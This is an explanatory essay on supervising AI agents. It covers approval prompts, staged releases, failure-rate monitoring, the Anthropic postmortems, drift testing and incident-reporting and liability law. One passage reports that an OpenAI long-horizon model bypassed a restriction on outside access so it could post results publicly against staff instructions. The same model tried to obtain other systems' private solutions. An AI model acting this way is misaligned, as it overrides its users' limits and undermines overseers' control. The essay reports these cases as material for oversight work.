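Fewer approval prompts don't guarantee better decisions. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to allow or deny every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an automatic reviewer passed on, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

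The group that decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, and the group with the automatic reviewer blocked 53.9%. The people who wrote their own rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18 but blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Perhaps having written a rule made them feel that the action had already passed a check, though the study didn't test this.

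The results don't show that constant prompts are best. Eighteen prompts in one short session may be too few to cause fatigue, and the participants weren't risking their own money. Some may simply have liked the idea of travel insurance. Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules, so the assignment wasn't fully random. But the study is a good reason to measure how many wrong actions a design stops as well as how many prompts it saves.

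Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied where in a long task users should check an agent's work. Their model compares the time a check takes with the time needed to find an early mistake and redo everything after it, based on how likely each step is to fail and how long it would take to repeat. In a test with 48 people, checks placed this way cut the time to finish a task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The model minimises time and assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step. If nobody can reverse a payment, the user has to check it before the agent makes it, however reliable the agent usually is.

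The evidence favours letting software handle routine actions and asking people only about those that are costly, hard to reverse or outside the request, with a plain statement of what the action would do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found in May that adapting prompts to risk was the only approach claimed to offer both security and few interruptions, and that no product had adopted it. Anthropic's monitor, which partly takes this approach, has since become the default in Claude Code. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

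### Delays and ways back

A delay lets people stop an action without having to approve every one. The software could hold each order for an hour and notify the owner, who needs to respond only if the order is wrong. For the $200 purchase, if the owner reads 70% of the notices in time and recognises every mistake, the expected loss falls from $4 to $1.20. A delay doesn't work for urgent orders, such as booking the last table at a restaurant, and owners may learn to ignore notices just as they ignore approval prompts.

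The loss in the rule for asking is smaller when an action can be undone. Suppose an agent makes a wrong $200 purchase that has a 90% chance of being returnable for $8 in postage and a 10% chance of being a total loss. The average loss is then 0.9 × $8 + 0.1 × $200, or $27.20. If the agent has a 2% chance of error, the expected loss is 54 cents, which is less than the cost of asking. If returns worked only 75% of the time, the expected loss would be $1.12, and the agent should ask. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would help users decide how closely to look.

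Reversing an agent's action often depends on somebody else. The restaurant agreed not to charge Benning for the dinner she hadn't wanted, but when Mint spoke to her she was still waiting for the bikini and hoping she could return it. American law limits what customers lose to unauthorised payments, typically to $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, according to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*. It is unclear whether an agent's mistake counts as unauthorised. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, told Kiplinger that once a customer has authorised an AI to act, banks hold the customer responsible. The legal limits may not cover store credit at all.

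An agent can stop just before a step that can't be undone. A refund, for example, would not have helped Robb once a stranger knew where he lived. One of Horvitz's principles is that an uncertain system should do less but do it correctly. Muse could have negotiated a price and let Robb give out his address himself, and Benning's agent could have put the bikini in the basket without checking out.

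## Finding and correcting failures across many users

Checking actions one at a time can miss faults that show up only across many users. If an update makes an agent book the wrong Friday for one owner in fifty, each booking may look normal, and the fault becomes visible only when someone compares many bookings. The maker can limit how many people such a fault reaches by releasing the update in stages, and can find it sooner by counting failures afterwards.

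### Releasing an update in stages

Suppose an agent handles ten million errands a day, and its maker has a new version that passed every test. In a staged release, the maker gives the new version to small groups first and widens access only if it behaves well.

The new version first runs beside the old one. Software sends each request to both, but carries out only the old version's actions and logs the new version's proposals. Where the two differ, reviewers decide which was right. The new version's mistakes can't reach users this way, but the method works well only for the first few steps of an errand. If the new version picks a different restaurant, for example, nobody knows how that restaurant's website would have responded.

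Staff then use the new version for their own errands. They notice things that no test measures and can explain what went wrong, but they are unlikely to be typical of later users.

In the third stage, the maker gives the new version to a small share of users, such as 1%. It should choose these users at random, because volunteers tend to be more experienced, and compare their results with those of a random group that still has the old version. Christmas shopping may make errands harder that week, but it will do so for both groups. After this comparison, the maker widens access in steps.

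| Stage | New version's errands that take effect | Example of a stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | None | Stop if the new version is the wrong one in 60 or more of 100 disagreements |
| Staff | A few thousand a day | Stop after any payment, deletion or disclosure that nobody authorised |
| 1% of users | 100,000 a day | Stop if failures exceed those in the comparison group by more than chance would explain |
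| 10%, then 50% | 1 million, then 5 million a day | Apply the same rule, with separate counts for different kinds of user |

If two versions are equally good, the first rule would trigger only about 3% of the time. The maker should write down all the rules before the first stage starts, because a bad result is easy to explain away once a launch date is near.

Each stage also has to last long enough for failures to appear. A severe failure that occurs in one errand in a million has about a 10% chance of turning up during one day at the 1% stage, and a 63% chance over ten days. Some failures take time to surface, however many people use the agent. An owner may not discover a booking for the wrong Friday until they arrive at the restaurant, so a three-day stage would miss most of these mistakes. Engineers call this waiting time a soak period. But a longer one keeps everybody else on the old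 version for longer, with any faults that the new one repairs.

### What limited internal use revealed at OpenAI

Even the second stage can expose failures that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work unattended for very long periods. When some OpenAI staff began using it, the model often kept trying after it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and reported back.

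In one case, the staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and bypassed a restriction on outside access to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cite it. So even a small, closely watched release had an effect that nobody could undo. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

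OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. To build such a test, a developer generally saves the conditions in which the failure arose (the request, the files, the tools) and writes down what must not happen. The developer then varies the details, so that the model can't pass by learning one case, and runs every variant several times. OpenAI also wanted the new tests to run as long as real use does, since its older tests suited models that worked for shorter periods.

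The model had been worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so OpenAI also trained it to remember them. A new monitor examines the whole sequence of actions rather than each one separately, and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI reports that improvements on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in use, but gives no figures.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One of these was a command that timed out but would otherwise have shut down every program the model was allowed to shut down on that machine. The low rating makes sense if little of value was running there, but not if OpenAI gave it because the command happened to time out.

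Replays are also weaker evidence than they seem because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a model may not repeat the same misbehaviour. If an unrepaired model misbehaves in 30% of replays, a single replay will be clean 70% of the time. The chance that every replay is clean falls below 5% only after nine replays.

OpenAI says it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. Its monitoring may have missed some cases, but its process is a good model for other makers: start with few users, watch closely, pause access, run new tests, and then restore limited access.

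### Noticing that the failure rate has risen

After release, a maker needs to tell a real rise in failures from an unlucky week. A cumulative-sum test does this by keeping a running score. Suppose an agent normally fails at 2% of tasks and the maker wants to know if the rate has risen to 4%. A failure is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%, so each failure adds the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693, to the score. A success is slightly less likely at 4%, so each success subtracts ln(0.98/0.96), or about 0.021. The score never falls below zero:

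new score = max(0, old score + 0.693 after a failure, or − 0.021 after a success).

Without the floor at zero, a year of good results would push the score so low that a new fault would take months to bring it back up.

While the failure rate is 2%, the score tends to fall, by an average of 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0206, or −0.0063 per task. At 4% it rises by 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206, or 0.0079 per task. If the maker sets the alarm at a score of 5, detection takes roughly 5/0.0079, or 630 tasks. (The average is somewhat shorter in practice, because the floor stops the score from sinking early on.)

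About 25 of those 630 tasks fail, compared with 13 at the normal rate, so the fault causes failures for about a dozen people. The test can't reach its threshold without these extra failures, so those people are affected before the fault is detected.

The threshold also determines the number of false alarms. With a threshold of 5, the score reaches it by chance about once in 28,000 tasks. That might be one false alarm a month for a small company, but at ten million tasks a day it is one every four minutes. Raising the threshold to 20 would put false alarms decades apart even at that volume, and detection would still take only about 2,500 tasks. Large makers can therefore set very high thresholds.

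The calculation assumes that the maker learns immediately whether each task failed, which is rarely true of errands. If owners report only one failure in ten, the reported rate rises from 0.2% to 0.4%, and detection takes about 6,500 tasks instead of 630. Delay is worse than underreporting. If complaints arrive a day after the errand, an agent with ten million tasks a day will have caused 200,000 extra failures before the first complaint. A quick signal, such as how often owners cancel a booking within an hour, may be more useful than a more accurate one that arrives late.

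### Why rare groups need their own counts

Suppose one task in 1,000 comes from people who operate the agent with a screen reader, and an update raises their failure rate from 2% to 50%. The overall rate rises only to 2.05%. The score in the example tends to rise only when the rate is above about 2.9%, so the alarm would not go off even though the agent failed these users half the time. A separate count for them would reach the threshold after about 15 of their tasks, or about 15,000 tasks overall, which takes a couple of minutes at ten million tasks a day.

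Keeping separate counts for each group produces more false alarms. If each task belongs to ten groups, by language, device, shop and so on, there will be about ten times as many at the same threshold. The maker also has to know who belongs to which group, and some people would rather not tell it that they use a screen reader. As with the coverage tables for training data, the counts help only the groups that somebody thought to list.

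### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

A failure rate can also rise when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that arose in August 2025 in the systems that deliver its models' answers to users.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted.

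The share of users affected was much larger than the initial share of requests because people send many requests. Even at a failure rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance that at least one goes wrong. In this case the requests were not independent, because once a wrong server had answered someone, it usually answered their follow-up messages too. Some people therefore had far more failures than the average suggests.

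The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on one type of server. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious error. It affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

An attempted repair exposed the third fault. Anthropic's software had sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and in December 2024 engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. This fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, including whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched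 on. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may have affected some requests to two other models. Anthropic's account doesn't include the share of requests affected by the second or third fault.

Anthropic had most of a staged release in place. It ran benchmarks and safety tests and released changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults. Its tests were too noisy, and Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which hid the damage. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change to the servers.

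A benchmark could have revealed little about the first fault. Even if every misrouted request had failed, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered a score of 80% only to 79.4%. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves such a score by about 2.5 points either way. The cumulative-sum test described above would have done no better, since the failure rate would have risen only from 2% to 2.8%. A test that counted results separately for each type of server could have caught the fault quickly.

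Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests and to continuously test the systems that serve users. The second promise addresses the routing error, because a test on a correctly configured server can't reveal that some users' requests are going to a different one.

### The same problem in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more changes that had made answers worse. This time the faults were in the products around the model. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default level of reasoning to shorten long waits. From 26 March, a faulty update made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which turned out to make Claude Code worse at programming. Anthropic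 had corrected all three by 20 April.

The second change had passed code reviews by people and software, automated tests, and internal use. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made the problem hard to reproduce. Many employees were also using a different version of the product from the public. Internal use is a real test only if staff use the version that customers will get, and Anthropic now plans to have more of them do so. It also promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model's work worse.

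Anthropic had tested the instruction about length internally for several weeks without finding a problem. One test showed a 3% drop only after Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the instructions one at a time. Anthropic says users' reports allowed it to find and fix the problems. According to InfoQ (2026), one user, Stella Laurenzo, had analysed 6,852 files of recorded sessions and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account closely matches the symptoms she described, though it does not confirm everything she claimed. She could do this analysis because Claude Code's records were available to her, whereas an owner whose household agent keeps no readable log could not.

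### Drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, tools or behaviour that makes earlier test results less valid. Outsiders can look for it by running the same test every day. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of about a hundred small tasks, such as naming a bird in a photograph or finding a route on a transit map. A full run on 16 models costs less than $50. From 17 to 31 August 2026, the models' scores varied enough from day to day to change their ranking, but no model's scores rose or fell steadily.

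The researchers conclude that models may both improve and degrade after release, but their data don't establish this because they report no test of whether the changes exceed chance. If a model had an independent 70% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, its score would typically vary by up to 9 points either way even if the model stayed the same. The real variation is probably smaller, since many tasks turn out the same way every time. But the two best models averaged 73% and 72%, close enough that they would be expected to swap places occasionally by chance. An earlier trial in July recorded a slight drop for GPT-5.6 Sol two days before OpenAI announced changes to it. The timing suggests a connection, but it is a single case. A year of daily results would allow a cumulative-sum test for each model, which could make the method more informative.

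When people build agents for themselves, often nobody counts the failures. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes the legal department of a large aerospace company, where staff without engineering training had built an agent that handled sensitive work. When somebody asked how the department would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, nobody knew.

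An AI agent can get worse even if its owner changes nothing, for example because its model is updated, a login expires, or the documents it searches go out of date. The most troublesome cases produce no error message, because the agent keeps giving answers that look complete but are based on less information.

Levy and Berger propose a readiness contract, a short list of conditions that software checks on a schedule and after every relevant change. For an agent that extracts information from documents, the software would check that the agent can reach the documents, that sample questions find current material, that the agent's tools return the expected fields, that its output has the required structure, and that someone is responsible for the agent. A household version might check each morning that the agent can read the shared family calendar and still handles a known test request correctly.

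When a condition fails, people shouldn't rely on the agent until somebody has investigated, though some of its answers may still be right. If the software can't check a condition, it reports "unknown" rather than assuming that the condition holds. Levy and Berger tried a prototype on six scenarios they had written themselves, and it reached the expected conclusion in all of them. They call this an initial feasibility assessment, and it doesn't measure how many real faults the checks would miss. The prototype also runs on a language model, so it can drift like the agents it checks.

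### What no single company can see

Suppose a widely used payment page changes its layout, and agents from eight makers start ordering everything twice. Each maker gets a few complaints and may attribute them to user error. The shop gets all the complaints but doesn't know which orders came from agents. Only somebody who collects reports from all the makers would recognise that the complaints have the same cause.

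Public incident databases help find failures across many users. A non-profit organisation runs the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, mostly from news stories, though anyone can submit one. These collections help makers learn how agents fail, but they can't show how often, because nobody knows how many errands went well. They also depend on publicity, so they are likely to miss minor failures, such as a duplicate order of washing powder, that newspapers don't report as they would a chief executive's bank balances appearing in a company chat.

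Companies have better information but less reason to share it. OpenAI says it learns of safety incidents through automated monitoring, staff, user feedback, regulators and the press, among other sources. It then decides whether the law requires a report. Two laws now set reporting duties specifically for AI.

### Reporting duties in the EU and California

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. A July 2026 amendment gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance on this plan, including a template.

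Article 73 requires the same providers to report serious incidents, which are deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* requires a report as soon as the provider has established that its system probably caused the incident, and sets final deadlines counted from the day the provider learns of the incident. A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

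California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. As enacted, it requires developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

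| Law | Event | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| EU, Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| EU, Article 73 | Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

Under *Article 113*, the EU AI Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, and the exceptions don't mention the reporting duty in Article 73. But the EU has postponed the definition of high-risk systems, along with other rules, to December 2027 and August 2028, dates that the law firm Paul, Weiss also gives. The reporting duty therefore seems to have little practical effect before those dates.

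The details are unsettled too. The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on reporting by August 2025. It published a draft for comment that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and in November it still listed the guidance as in preparation. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the examples in the draft point to a broad reading of the duty. Where other EU rules already require equivalent reports, as they do for critical infrastructure, only breaches of fundamental rights would need a separate report under the Act.

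An employer may be the first to notice that a recruitment agent rejects everyone with a foreign degree. It would normally tell the provider, which then reports the failure to the authorities. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the employer must report it if the provider can't be reached or doesn't answer within 24 hours. Authorities have seven days to act on a report. For many systems whose maker also built the underlying model, reports will go to the EU's AI Office rather than a national authority, which should make patterns across countries easier to see.

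Neither law would cover most of the failures that owners of personal agents complain about. A shopping agent is normally not high-risk in the EU, and a double order falls far below California's thresholds. If a fault cost a million households $5 each, no household would have suffered serious harm, and the maker would probably not have to report it under either law. A voluntary scheme in which makers share anonymous reports of minor failures could cover these cases, but each maker would have to trust its rivals not to use the reports in their advertising.

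### Repairing the agent

Restoring an earlier version is usually the fastest repair, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. This works only if the maker has kept that version and the websites and tools the agent uses still work with it. The older version may also lack later fixes for other problems. Even a simple correction can take time to reach everybody. Anthropic deployed its routing fix on 4 September 2025, but the fix did not reach all users of Amazon's cloud service until 18 September.

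A rollback changes only what the agent does next. It doesn't cancel wrong bookings already made, and the notes the agent kept for its owner may still contain mistakes from the faulty version. If that version wrongly noted that the owner prefers Saturdays, the restored version will keep booking Saturdays. The maker needs logs of which version did what so that it can find the affected errands and notes.

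If the fault lies in the model's learned behaviour and every earlier version has it too, the maker has to change the instructions or retrain the model. Changing the instructions takes minutes, but even one sentence can do unexpected damage, as Anthropic's line about short answers did. Retraining takes longer and can change unrelated behaviour. After either change, the maker should run the tests built from the original failure, then test the agent on new errands, and then go through the release stages again. If users are suffering, the maker can reasonably skip the stages when rolling back to a version with a long record. A new repair should still go through them because it has no record and can introduce a fault itself, as happened with the third Anthropic fault.

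Under the EU rules, after a serious incident, a provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later assessment of the causes. The provider should therefore save an exact copy of the faulty version, its settings and its logs before changing anything. This is good practice in any case, since a fault that disappears in a rollback is hard to study afterwards.

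### Telling users

People with a wrong booking in their calendar need to know about it before the date arrives. A useful notice would list the errands that may have gone wrong and what to check, such as "Your agent booked two tables between 3 and 5 October. Please check the dates." If the maker only announces that it has fixed some problems, every owner has to search through weeks of errands, and most of them won't do that.

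In 2025 Anthropic informed users through a public status page, *Model output quality* (2025). The page reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes, and on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault, that it had resolved the incident and published its technical account. Such notice was probably sufficient for a chatbot, since people can judge an odd answer when they read it, but it would not be for an agent, whose owner may never have seen the step that went wrong. After the 2026 faults, Anthropic also reset all subscribers' usage limits, which gave them some compensation but did not identify which of their programs to check.

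### Who pays

In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts will have to decide what that means for an agent that people know will sometimes make mistakes.

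The maker also remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale while the product is under its control, for instance from an update or the lack of a necessary security update. This rule suits agents because their makers change them often. An agent on the market before December stays under the older rules, at least until an update changes it substantially.

The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for their work. If a household agent deleted a family's only copies of its photographs, the family could claim, but it might have no claim if a free backup existed. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves. Annica Benning's unwanted bikini and Shane Mac's exposed bank balances would therefore probably not be covered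 even if they had happened in the EU under these rules. Jason Lemkin's database probably wouldn't be covered either, because it held business records. Such users would have to rely on their contract with the maker or on consumer and data protection law.

Proof is the hardest part of a claim, because an owner can't inspect the model and may not know which version was running when the damage occurred. The directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when the claimant has shown that this is likely but technical complexity would make it excessively difficult to prove. A maker that keeps proper logs of versions, actions and complaints can use them to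 find faults in its product and to defend itself in court.
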